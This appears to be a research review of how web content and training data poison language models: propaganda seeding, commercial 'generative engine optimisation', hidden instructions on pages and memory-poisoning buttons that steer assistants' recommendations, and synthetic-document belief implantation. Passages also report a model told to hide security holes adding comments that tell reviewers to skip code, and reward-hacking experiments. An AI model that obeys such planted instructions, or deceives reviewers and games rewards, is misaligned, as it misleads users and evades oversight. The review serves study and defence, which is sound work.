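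*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the Pravda network and other EU-sanctioned domains from the model's training data. The developers also filtered Russian-language text by topic, reasoning that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, so most of the available text gives the state's position. A government that can remove competing evidence in this way increases its claims' share of the text on a topic without publishing anything new.

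Evidence from chatbots with web search is less clear. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that the language of the question made only a marginal difference, according to Riddle Russia. That may not hold for languages with very little text online, where a search has fewer pages to choose from. Researchers could check this with the *SWARM* (2026) dataset, which contains search results for 20 Russian propaganda narratives in nine languages. Human annotators marked whether each page supports the narrative, so the proportion of supporting pages in each language almost directly measures topic share for retrieval. Comparing that proportion with chatbots' answers to the same questions would show whether chatbots err more often in the languages where propaganda makes up more of the results.

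## Commercial manipulation of product and brand recommendations

Nobody can grade a chatbot's advice about which running shoes to buy the way NewsGuard graded chatbots on the Pravda network's claims, which were false. Honest reviewers disagree, shoes that suit one runner hurt another, and every manufacturer publishes pages promoting its own shoes. Companies have a financial motive to influence the advice, and some pay agencies to do it. The agencies call this service generative engine optimisation (GEO), named after search engine optimisation (SEO), the older business of making web pages rank higher in search results.

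### Clean evidence about a brand

For a factual question, the competing evidence is the text that gives the true answer. The closest equivalent for a preference is independent text, meaning reviews, test reports and forum posts by people who judged a product without payment or instructions from a seller. A clean model would have learned about brands only from such text. It might strongly favour one brand or have no preference, and poisoning would move it away from that position.

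The web is full of marketing, so no model trained on it is free of commercial influence. An experiment like that of Graf and colleagues can therefore only measure how far planted text shifts a model that has already learned from a mixture of independent and promotional text.

Rival sellers can publish pages against each other, which complicates matters. Suppose 600 independent pages favour kettle brand A and 400 favour brand B.

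| Seeded pages | Share of all pages that favour A |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 1,000 for A | 80% |
| 1,000 for B | 30% |
| 1,000 for each | 53% |
| 10,000 for each | 50.5% |

When both sellers publish heavily, recommendations end up split almost evenly between them, whatever the independent reviewers thought. Neither seller gains much, and the buyer loses the benefit of the reviews.

Competition between brands also shows a limit of the count hypothesis. Suppose 250 pages were enough to make a model prefer kettle A to kettle B, regardless of the rest of the corpus. If B's maker also published 250 pages, the model would have to prefer each kettle to the other, which is impossible. The amount of opposing text must therefore matter, at least when that text is as direct and one-sided as the poison. Ordinary reviews may counter the poison much more weakly, but the brand-pair training experiments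 couldn't show how much more weakly.

### One page in ten or one in 100,000

Suppose a shopper asks an assistant for the best office chair, and the assistant fetches ten pages, one of which a chair maker has seeded. The seeded page makes up 10% of the fetched pages. If the training corpus contains 100,000 pages about the same choice, including the seeded one, that page makes up 0.001% of them. If every page has equal weight, the chair maker would need about 11,100 seeded pages to reach 10% in training as well.

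The seeded page may also count for more than a tenth of the evidence, because its author can write it as a direct answer to the shopper's question. Martinez (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* and found that relevance to the question and position in the prompt are the most reproducible influences on which sources a model uses.

All this depends on the search returning the page. Martinez splits the probability that an assistant cites a page into three factors:

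P(cited) = P(search) × P(fetched | search) × P(cited | fetched)

In one study from the review, ChatGPT answered without searching the web in 57.8% of runs. If an assistant searches 42% of the time, fetches the seeded page in one search out of five and cites it half the times it fetches it, it cites the page in only about 4% of its answers. When the assistant doesn't search, the chair maker's pages can affect the answer only if the model learned from them in training.

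Search results also change quickly. Another study in the review looked at which pages Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, cited on two dates two months apart. Only 18% of the pages overlapped, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. A seller who relies on retrieval may therefore have to keep publishing.

### Experiments that supplied the page to the model

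Early research mostly skipped the search stage and tested how a page could affect a model's answer once the model had it. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) named the field in *GEO*. They collected 10,000 questions with the top five Google results for each, and had GPT-3.5 write answers from those five pages. They then rewrote one page in nine ways and measured its share of the words in the answer, giving more weight to words that appeared early.

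An unaltered page had an average share of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Repeating keywords from the question, an old SEO trick, lowered it to 17.7%. The rise from 19.3% to 27.2% is the source of the claim that GEO improves visibility by "up to 40%". Marketers often present that figure as a promise of a high ranking in ChatGPT, as Martinez points out, although the experiment guaranteed the page a place among the five. The added statistics also didn't strictly have to be true.

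Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, gave Llama 2 a list of ten invented coffee machines and asked it to recommend an affordable one. They then used a computer search to find a string of mostly meaningless tokens that, when added to the description of a $199 machine, made the model recommend that machine first. Without the string, the model almost never recommended it.

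The effect was fragile. When the researchers shuffled the product list, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of 200 trials, and a string for a second machine hurt about as often as it helped. Strings optimised on many orderings worked better. Finding the strings also required access to the model's internal calculations, which companies don't provide for their commercial assistants.

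Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, attacked products in public use. They published pages for invented cameras on their own website and asked Bing Copilot to choose between one of them and real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Copilot recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time. After they added instructions to its page in text invisible to human visitors, the rate rose to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

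In most of the tests, the researchers told the assistant to search their site because their pages would not have ranked highly in an ordinary search. The experiment shows that hidden text can outweigh a famous name once the page is in the prompt, but a seller would still have to get the page there.

### Getting a new page cited

Rewriting a page for the model can make it harder to find in search. SAGEO Arena, a 2026 benchmark that Martinez describes, includes the search stage and covers 171,003 documents. In its tests, optimising only the body text of pages reduced their presence in the top 20 search results by about 9% and their final citations by 6%.

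Some false pages influence chatbot answers without any special technique. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Because this happened so quickly, the systems must have retrieved the article rather than learned it in training.

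The topic was a data void, with no accurate pages to compete. A Business Insider reporter then published a rival ranking with herself in first place, but it did not displace Germain's. Germain suggested that his claim had more support by then, from a few blog posts and his own BBC article, which repeated the claim while explaining that it was false.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a more controlled version of this test on ten assistants, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and several Chinese products. They first asked 120 questions and recorded 17,211 citations. The 20 most-cited sites accounted for 20.5% to 70.8% of citations, depending on the assistant. On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of an assistant's ten most-cited sites. Assistants from companies that run their own content platforms also cited those platforms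 disproportionately often. Baidu-owned sites made up 24.4% of the citations from Baidu's assistant Wenxin, almost 14 times their share in other assistants' citations.

They then published 27 articles on nine popular platforms, covering an invented concept, an opinion on a widely discussed subject, and an invented product. Each article contained distinctive details that had not appeared in the assistants' earlier answers. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) similarly checked ChatGPT's answers before putting pages on 56 invented topics online.

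Over the next seven days, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. The next table counts only answers from the day an assistant first cited an article on that topic.

| Topic | Assistants that cited an article | Answers that cited an article | Answers that repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
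| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that existing discussion diluted the opinion articles. The invented product had no reviews to contradict it either, but questions about what to buy also return pages about real competitors. The rows cover different assistants, so comparing results within one assistant is safer. Wenxin cited the articles in 64.0% of answers about the concept and 13.3% of answers about each of the other topics, which fits dilution. But Alibaba's Qwen never cited the articles on the concept and cited those on the product 57.1% of the time. The experiment used only one topic of each type, so it can't separate the effect of the amount of competing text from that of other differences between topics.

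Where a message appeared mattered more than how many copies there were. In five matched comparisons, single articles on sites that an assistant often cites appeared in answers sooner than similar articles on sites it rarely cites. Among the rarely cited sites, the most successful one needed 20 posts before an assistant picked it up, and 40 posts on self-hosted WordPress pages produced no citations within a week. Germain's personal site did much better, perhaps because search engines had already indexed it and associated it with a working journalist.

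The researchers also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and one assistant cited a post within an hour. This was a single purchase, so it can't show how often such services work.

### A paid network in China

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, studied a much larger operation. They paid a vendor for two articles about a fictitious company and used the accounts that published them to find others. They identified 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms, with 466,357 articles that they classed as paid promotion. Most of the brands were ordinary consumer businesses, but the network also promoted health products and financial services. On Bilibili, one of the three platforms, the median account had nine followers, so human readers were probably not the main audience.

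Most of these labels are inferences. Only 11% of the articles name an identified client in the title, and the researchers classified the rest by wording, similarity to other titles and the account's history. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 89% of a sample of 153 articles.

The articles were increasingly ranked lists that answered a shopper's question and put the client first. On the network's core Bilibili accounts, lists like these grew from 16% of paid articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants added web search. One campaign promoted a bicycle brand through 1,185 articles from 188 accounts. Many of the articles described the market as "one king and four queens". When the researchers asked Wenxin to rank road bikes, two of its three answers described the same hierarchy. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

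The team asked nine Chinese and American assistants nine shopping questions and traced the 1,580 pages the assistants cited. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages. Adding apparent copies on other sites raised the share to 7.2%, and adding every page that mentioned the relevant client raised it to 20%. The 20% figure is an upper limit because some of those pages are genuine coverage. Wenxin had the highest shares, from 18% to 38%.

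In a further test on 14 clients, the assistants named the client in 52% of 334 answers and a leading brand in the same category in 68%. These figures don't measure the campaigns' effect, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named the clients without the campaigns, and some clients also have independent coverage. Comparing the clients with similar brands that hadn't paid for promotion would be more informative than comparing them with market leaders.

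Clients with more paid articles in the previous year did not appear in more answers. With only 14 clients, this test could have missed a weak or moderate relationship, but a separate test on 40 clients gave the same result. This may be because an assistant fetches only a few pages, so once a seller has a suitable page among them, another thousand pages elsewhere add little. The assistants were far more likely to cite accounts on some platforms than on others. Among accounts that had published for the 14 clients, they cited 13 of 62 on Baijiahao, which Baidu owns, but only 4 of 391 on Bilibili.

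### When every seller takes part

When one page gains a larger share of an answer, other pages lose share. Aggarwal and colleagues optimised all five pages for each question and found that adding citations to every page increased the visibility of the page ranked fifth by 115.1% and reduced that of the top page by 30.3%. They regarded this as good news for small businesses, but a disreputable seller in fifth place would benefit just as much.

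Nestaas and colleagues found that sellers who can manipulate assistants face a prisoner's dilemma. They asked assistants to choose among four products and increased the number of pages with hidden instructions. A seller gained by adding instructions whatever the others did. But as more sellers added them, the assistants recommended all four products less often, and Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything.

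Milder techniques have similar effects. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested claims of expert endorsement on three commercial models. When a single seller made such a claim, it had the same effect as a 0.17-point increase in the product's rating. When all brands made such claims, the benefit to each fell from 0.802 to 0.007 on the study's scale. Brands that made no such claims while their competitors made them received no recommendations.

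Some of these techniques may have little effect. C-SEO Bench, a 2025 benchmark that Martinez reviews, tested rewriting methods across several subject areas. Only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject showed a significant improvement, little more than chance might produce. The gains also shrank as more pages adopted the methods.

If seeded pages shape training in the same way, rival campaigns will partly cancel each other out, and sellers who publish more than their rivals will have the advantage. A small manufacturer with an honest product and no budget for generative engine optimization would be most likely to lose out.

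### Where marketing becomes poisoning

All marketing tries to change what people say about a product, so a page isn't poison just because it is meant to influence a model. Martinez proposes four tests. The facts should stay true after optimisation, the evidence should be genuine, the page should inform readers without giving the model hidden commands, and the seller should disclose its interest and treat competitors fairly. These tests sort common practices roughly as follows.

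| Practice | Is it poisoning? |
|---|---|
| A company describes its product accurately on its own site or in labelled advertisements | No |
| It reorganises an accurate page so that assistants can find and quote it more easily | No |
| It publishes a list of the ten best products on its own site, with its own in first place | If it invents the tests behind the ranking or hides its interest |
| An agency publishes such lists through accounts that pose as news outlets or experts | Yes |
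| A seller publishes fake reviews, invented test results or false claims about a rival | Yes |
| A page or link carries hidden instructions to an assistant | An attack on the assistant, but not belief poisoning |

Self-published rankings are common. Germain cited a study that asked ChatGPT for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT used a blog post in which a company ranked itself first.

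Disguised lists count as poisoning even when every sentence in them is accurate, because they misrepresent how much independent text there is. Fifty accounts that pose as independent reviewers, for example, make one seller's opinion look like fifty people's. The hardest cases involve pages that disclose their source and are individually true but selective. In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (陈 and 朱, 2026), two competition-law scholars at Nankai University argue that frequent publication isn't unlawful in itself. They would ask whether the content is true, whether readers can recognise it as commercial, and whether the campaign as a whole misleads consumers or harms fair competition.

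Training includes no check for honesty, so a page's honesty doesn't determine how strongly it affects a model. For example, 10,000 accurate pages from a large company may well shift a model's preference further than 100 fake reviews. A developer who wants balanced recommendations therefore has to consider honest marketing too.

Unlike seeded opinions, hidden instructions can target an assistant's memory, a store of notes about one user that carries over between conversations. Microsoft (2026) reported on websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons open an assistant with a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days, its researchers found about 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. Once in memory, the instruction can bias later answers to that user but not to anyone else, and the user can delete it. Microsoft called this "AI Recommendation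 Poisoning" but gave no figure for how often it worked.

### Rules and platform responses

China has gone furthest in treating GEO as a regulatory problem. Its Advertising Law requires advertisements to be recognisable as such, and a 2024 guide applies this to unlabelled promotional content online, according to Tang and colleagues. In March 2026, a national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category within days. The internet regulator then began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and a bulletin in September listed malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. China also has voluntary standards for the GEO industry, which cover vendor contracts, pricing, manipulation and how to measure visibility (Pentzek, 2026, *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*).

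The network that Tang and colleagues studied changed its articles but kept publishing. Titles that promised a ranking fell from 50% of its core Bilibili articles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles that asked a shopper's question became more common. The number of accounts publishing each month didn't fall after the broadcast. In early September, the bicycle campaign switched within days from rankings to other formats, including articles that called rankings misleading before giving the brand's "real" standing. The switch coincided with the regulator's bulletin, but the data can't show that the bulletin caused it.

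陈 and 朱 argue that existing Chinese law lets regulators punish a company for an invented ranking without showing that any assistant repeated it. Proving that the company disrupted an assistant's operation would take much more evidence, such as records of what it published and repeated tests over time, since a single answer may be chance. They would place the main responsibility on a company that orders false claims, and hold an agency liable too if it knowingly helps. An AI provider would not be exempt, but it would not be responsible for everything it cites either. They also warn that deleting the original article may not be enough, because copies elsewhere can keep the claim in assistants' answers.

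AI companies have said less about planted opinions than about hidden instructions. Germain says Google and OpenAI told him that they knew about the problem and were working on it. Microsoft says that several reported attacks no longer work, and that Copilot filters suspicious prompts, separates users' instructions from outside content and lets users inspect its memory. None of these measures would stop an ordinary article that dishonestly praises a product.

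Such articles are hard to detect from their text. *GEO-Flag* (2026) introduces a benchmark for detecting optimised pages and notes a lack of systematic tools for doing so. It also argues that an assistant's single answer hides the competing sources that a list of search results would show. Martinez reports that some fluent rewrites evaded both text filters in one benchmark. A strict filter could also penalise small publishers that describe their own products honestly. Tang and colleagues recommend looking at accounts instead, because many accounts posting about the same obscure brand on the same day are easier to recognise than any one of their articles. The same signals could help a developer clean a training corpus if it records who published each page and when.

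### The lack of evidence for effects through training

No published study has shown that a real commercial campaign changed a model's preferences through training. Liu and colleagues excluded training from their experiment, and both their articles and Germain's page produced results quickly, which suggests that the assistants retrieved them. None of the 45 studies that Martinez reviewed found an effect that held over time and across platforms, even on whether assistants find a page in an ordinary search. The brand-pair experiments show that planted text can shift a small model's preferences in training, but the researchers put the text into the corpus themselves.

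Indirect evidence suggests that models learn brand preferences from their training data. When products looked identical, the models in *Incumbent Advantage* recommended only well-known brands, presumably because of what they had learned about the names. Almost any information about quality removed this advantage. The advantage probably reflects years of news, reviews and conversation as well as marketing, so a new company would find it hard to match with a few thousand planted pages.

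A model may also recognise a brand but rarely recommend it. In another study that Martinez reviews, ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of 112 start-ups' products by name but mentioned them in only 3.32% of answers to general questions about what to use.

Tang and colleagues' results leave some room for an effect through training. Assistants named a client in 59% of answers when at least one cited page mentioned it, and in 15% when none did. A preference learned in training could explain part of the 15%, but pages that an assistant fetched without citing, or a brand's ordinary reputation, could also explain it.

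A researcher could use the bicycle campaign to find out. It began in June 2024, and its phrase about one king and four queens appears in the titles of 254 articles on Bilibili alone, about as many documents as Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor. The researcher could turn off web search and ask models with training cutoffs before and after the campaign to describe the leading makers of road bikes. If only the later models used the phrase, they very probably learned it from the campaign or from text that copied it. To find out whether they also came to prefer the brand, the researcher would need to compare its ranking with those of similar brands that had no such campaign.

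## Changed answers and changed beliefs

A model may repeat a campaign's phrase about road bikes but still recommend another brand. Similarly, it may state a planted factual claim when asked about it but not rely on that claim in other tasks. In most poisoning experiments, researchers ask the model directly about the planted claim, whereas users are more likely to ask for a travel plan, a summary or advice that depends on it. A wrong answer to the direct question is therefore only partial evidence of harm.

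One of the falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues planted was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model trained on poisoned documents that make this claim could show the effect in several ways, and each needs its own test.

| What the model does | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Chooses the false answer | Ask whether cakes bake at 350°F or 450°F |
| Asserts it unprompted | Ask for a cake recipe |
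| Reasons from it | Ask for an estimate of a bakery's energy bill |
| Holds to it when challenged | Object that most bakers use 350°F |

Preference scores measure only a model's choice between answers. A change in that choice doesn't guarantee a change in the model's other behaviours, and a model can even act on a claim that it rejects when asked about it.

### A game that turns facts into decisions

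Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether training on false capitals affects the models' decisions. They trained each model twice from the same starting point, once with the added false sentences and once with the same number of extra true ones. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the false sentences from the damage that narrow training does by itself. In a side experiment, a Llama model trained only on true capitals still answered direct questions correctly, but it repeated an irrelevant passage in reply to all 768 decision questions.

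The main test is a guessing game that never appears in the training text:

1. A board holds eight cities, which are the country's true capital, the false one from the poison and six other capitals. Each city has a code of seven binary digits, and any two codes differ in exactly four places.
2. The model doesn't see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, one for each digit. Each question lists the four cities whose code has a 1 in that place and asks whether the capital is among them.
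3. The seven answers spell out a code, and a fixed rule picks the city with the closest one.

For example, Paris might have the code 1010101 and Berlin 1100110. Only the second, third, sixth and seventh questions distinguish the two cities. If the model gets one of these wrong, Paris is still closest. Berlin beats Paris only if at least three of the four answers match Berlin's code, or if two do and Berlin wins the tie-break. Because the rule never changes, any difference in the chosen city must come from the model's answers.

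The table shows the results with 1,000 added sentences per country, averaged over five training runs. In the last two columns, the first figure is for the model trained on true sentences and the second for the model trained on false ones.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct questions | False capital chosen in the game | True capital chosen in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
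| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear, 48 billion | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

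The attack succeeded almost completely in every model on the direct test. But the share of false choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

The rule allows one wrong answer, which explains part of this gap. But the gap also appears in individual answers. On one question where the two capitals called for different answers, the smallest poisoned model gave the answer that fit the false capital 42.4% of the time, compared with 27 to 29% for clean models. When the same model picked the capital from a list of eight cities, it chose the false one 94.5% of the time. The false belief therefore weakened mainly when the question changed from naming a city to judging whether the capital was in a group.

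One likely reason is that in the direct test, the model completes a short statement about a capital, which is close to what the poison trained it to do. A question about a group of four cities is quite different, and the model's original pretraining may matter more there. This would also make the direct test unusually favourable to the attacker. The game isn't a neutral measure of belief either, because the smallest model did poorly at it even after training on true sentences.

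### Damage that a direct question misses

In the game, Gemma chose the false capital about 10 points more often after poisoning and the true one 26 points less often. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the resulting code may be closest to that of a third city. An auditor who counts only the planted answer would miss these errors and underestimate the harm.

Poisoned models sometimes chose the false capital even when the fact had passed the direct test. With 500 false sentences per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three training runs). On 63 boards, the smallest clean model chose correctly and its poisoned counterpart chose the false capital. Of those boards, 26 involved facts that had passed the direct test, while two clean models disagreed in this way on only about three.

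Poisoning distorted decisions about as much for the facts that passed as for those that failed, and the log-probabilities explain why. In the smallest model, the true capital's lead had shrunk to almost nothing even for the facts that passed, at 0.15 natural-log units per token. For the facts that failed, the false capital led by 0.30.

A model can also write the false answer while ranking the true one higher. In another test, Llama 3.1 asserted a false capital in 17 replies, and in 10 of them it gave the true capital a higher probability per token. None of the three models tested asserted the true capital while ranking the false one higher. A preference score may therefore miss some false statements that a user would see.

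Asking a poisoned model to work step by step can make it use the false claim. Tian and Rizoiu asked poisoned models about the currency or continent of a country's capital. One model correctly answered the Chilean peso when it had to give only the currency for Chile's capital, but wrote Berlin and then the euro when it had to name the capital first. Across 231 questions, three poisoned models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first, and once when they didn't.

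The short form lets a model go from Chile to the peso without using the capital. Only four of the questions passed every check that the model knew the other facts involved, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often. Still, many current chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, which may give a planted claim more chances to affect the answer.

### The bushfire posts

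Real misinformation usually contains several claims. In January 2020, Facebook posts said that police in the Australian state of New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists during that summer's bushfires. The police had reported that 183 people faced legal action over the fires, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting them. The posts misstated both how many people were accused of arson and what action the police had taken.

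Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on the misleading posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral background text. In the main experiment, 100 passages made up 1.8% of the training text. They trained three models in each condition and gave each one 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Ten of the requests didn't mention arson.

In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on the misleading posts asserted that police had arrested people for arson. The figure was one in 36 after neutral training and three in 36 after training on the corrected posts. Thirteen of the 15 assertions came in reply to requests that didn't mention arson. Seven of the nine answers to requests for a public briefing included the claim. After training on the misleading posts, the three models made it in five, two and eight of their 12 answers.

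Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number of people arrested as 183. Others gave it as 13 or 133. A developer who searched the output for "183" would miss more than half of the false answers.

The researchers varied the number and the wording separately in new passages to find out which part of the posts caused the model to learn the claim. Each row of the table covers 12 answers.

| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers that assert arson arrests | Answers that give 183 |
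|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The models learned the number and the story independently. The wording alone produced the arrest claim, even alongside the correct number. It also replaced the accurate version. Models trained on the charges wording mentioned charges in at least half of their answers, while models trained on the arrests wording never did. The samples are small, but the wording had the same effect in all three training runs and with a second set of prompts.

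This complicates topic share, because a true page may correct one part of a false story and leave the rest uncorrected. A page that corrects 183 to 24 but still uses the phrase "arson arrests" would count as competing evidence on the number and as poison on the story.

Reducing the number of misleading passages from 100 to 25 made little difference in the one run that tested this. The model asserted the arrests in six of 12 answers, compared with five of 12 at the full dose. A single run can't establish how the effect depends on dose, but it shows that 25 passages can be enough when little in the new training text contradicts them.

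A model can also keep a false impression after it stops repeating the number that created it. When asked how many people police had charged, the models trained on the misleading posts gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies early in training, but in only three of 48 at the end. Many of the later replies said 133, which was still far too high. A decision based on whether the number exceeded 50 or 100 would have been wrong in 78 of 96 cases early on and in 86 at the end. Neutral training also led to 68 wrong decisions, so the posts explain only part of these errors.

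### Beliefs implanted with synthetic documents

Safety researchers sometimes plant false beliefs on purpose, for example to set a trap that would expose a misaligned model. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. A language model writes a detailed account of a world in which the false claim is true, then writes tens of thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers then fine-tune a finished model on these documents as if they were ordinary web text. No attacker could count on such favourable conditions, so the results suggest an upper limit on how deeply an attack could plant a belief.

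Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents per claim and tested it with multiple-choice and open questions. In their strictest test, they showed the model both the true and the false account and asked which was more likely. They chose claims of three kinds:

- false events after the model's training data ended, such as a $5 billion AI project called Gateway in place of the $500 billion Stargate project
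- false events from before that date, such as twelve countries bidding for the 2034 World Cup when Saudi Arabia was the only bidder
- blatant falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

The model adopted most of the claims, but its score on the strictest test fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. For instance, it used the false law of gravity to solve a physics problem, but then identified that law as false when given the two laws side by side.

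In another case, the documents claimed that human reviewers always skip code below a comment telling them to ignore it. The model almost always rejected this claim in the strictest test. But when the researchers told it to hide security holes in its code, it sometimes added such comments. Stating the claim in the prompt had the same effect, so a model can act on a claim without believing it in any deeper sense.

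### Plausibility and competing text

Slocum and colleagues extended this work to 24 false claims and added a fourth kind, technical claims that sound plausible, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Training was again most likely to succeed with claims that conflicted least with what the model had already learned. The model's rating of a claim's plausibility was a fairly weak predictor of success. The probability it assigned to the false answer before training was a better predictor, explaining close to 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

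This pattern fits the argument that true documents protect a model. A model's training data contains nothing that contradicts a false report about a later event, probably little about Roman concrete and methane, and an enormous amount about gravity. But these claims also differ in how much related knowledge they contradict. A false law of gravity conflicts with planetary orbits, satellites and most of a physics course, while a false report about a golfer's career conflicts with very little. To separate the two factors, an experiment would have to compare claims that contradict the same number of documents but different amounts of related knowledge.

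An implanted claim can also affect other beliefs. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a model with 3 billion parameters adjusted related beliefs to fit the new claim, but it also changed unrelated ones. A model with 8 billion parameters kept the unrelated beliefs stable but didn't always adjust the related ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports that models fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river.

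### Standing up to challenge

A user who doubts an answer can argue with the chatbot, and that might undo a shallow change. Slocum and colleagues tried several kinds of pressure on their fine-tuned Llama model. They told it that its recent training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They asked it to find the mistakes in a text that repeated the false claim. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions.

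Most implanted claims survived, except for some of the blatant ones. In the debates, the model often defended the claim with supporting details from the invented documents. In an experiment with a Qwen model, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning also made almost no difference, and a model that settled on an answer early in its reasoning rarely changed it. In one reasoning trace, the model noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes and still concluded that 450°F was best.

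The researchers compared this with stating the false claim in a persuasive prompt. The prompted model used the claim about as readily in practical tasks and estimates, but often abandoned it when challenged. Tests that only measured whether the model used the claim would have missed this difference.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tried to close that gap by teaching a model to treat anything in a special part of its prompt as its own knowledge. The researchers trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, stating each document's fact in that part of the prompt, and then tested it on new facts. It reasoned from most kinds of new fact nearly as often as models trained on each fact separately. But it gave up the fact more often than those models did when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed.

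These comparisons suggest that a model may be harder to argue out of a false claim if it learned the claim in training than if it read it on a retrieved page. The evidence is indirect, because a system prompt that asserts a claim differs from a web page returned by a search. Thousands of documents also supported the implanted claims, and nobody has run the same debates with a model that learned a claim from a few hundred pages during pretraining.

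### Beliefs that pass the tests

A model that passes all these tests might still be acting as if the documents were true without believing them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that confirming an implanted belief is as hard as confirming any other belief a model holds, and that role-play or sensitivity to context could still explain the model's answers.

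One response is to examine the model's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to use this activity to tell true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted claims as true. The researchers then trained stricter probes on examples that included other implanted claims, both true and false. These identified most of the false claims, but missed all the false events dated after the end of the training data and three of the five dated before it. The stricter probes may have detected quirks of the synthetic documents, which use more words that express surprise than ordinary web text does, so their results don't prove that the model disbelieved the claims they identified as false.

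Another response is to test how a belief affects later training. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used about 56,000 documents to teach a model that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) is compatible with good behaviour. The model spoke well of reward hacking, applied the idea in related tasks and defended it in debate. They then trained it on programming tasks that rewarded such cheating. This kind of training often makes models behave worse in general, which the new belief should have prevented. Instead, the model behaved worse than models that had never trained on the documents.

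When other documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, a link the model didn't have before, it did adopt those views after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add a new association fairly predictably but don't easily override an existing one, even when the usual tests suggest they have. Their documents concerned an attitude, but if the same is true of facts, a model may believe false claims on well-documented topics less deeply than tests suggest, because those claims have to replace something it already learned.

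### The measure behind a threshold

A model's preference can change at a far smaller dose than it takes to noticeably change its decisions. Tian and Rizoiu tested three larger models at three doses. The table shows how often each model preferred the false capital in direct questions, followed by the rise in false choices in the game, in percentage points.

| False sentences per country | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen3.5, 9 billion |
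|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100% / +6.0 | 100% / +0.3 | 98.3% / +0.8 |
| 1,000 | 98.6% / +10.3 | 99.4% / +1.7 | 99.6% / +2.4 |
| 4,000 | 99.7% / +17.2 | 100% / +4.5 | 100% / +5.3 |

On the direct test, 128 sentences had as much effect as 4,000, but in the game the effect was still growing at 4,000. The Gemma and Llama results at the lowest dose come from single runs with different training settings, so the exact increases are uncertain, but the rise from 1,000 to 4,000 sentences doesn't depend on those results.

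Synthetic documents show a similar pattern. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 documents were enough for most direct questions about the more plausible claims. But scores on blatantly false claims, and on the test that presents both accounts side by side, kept improving up to 40,000 documents.

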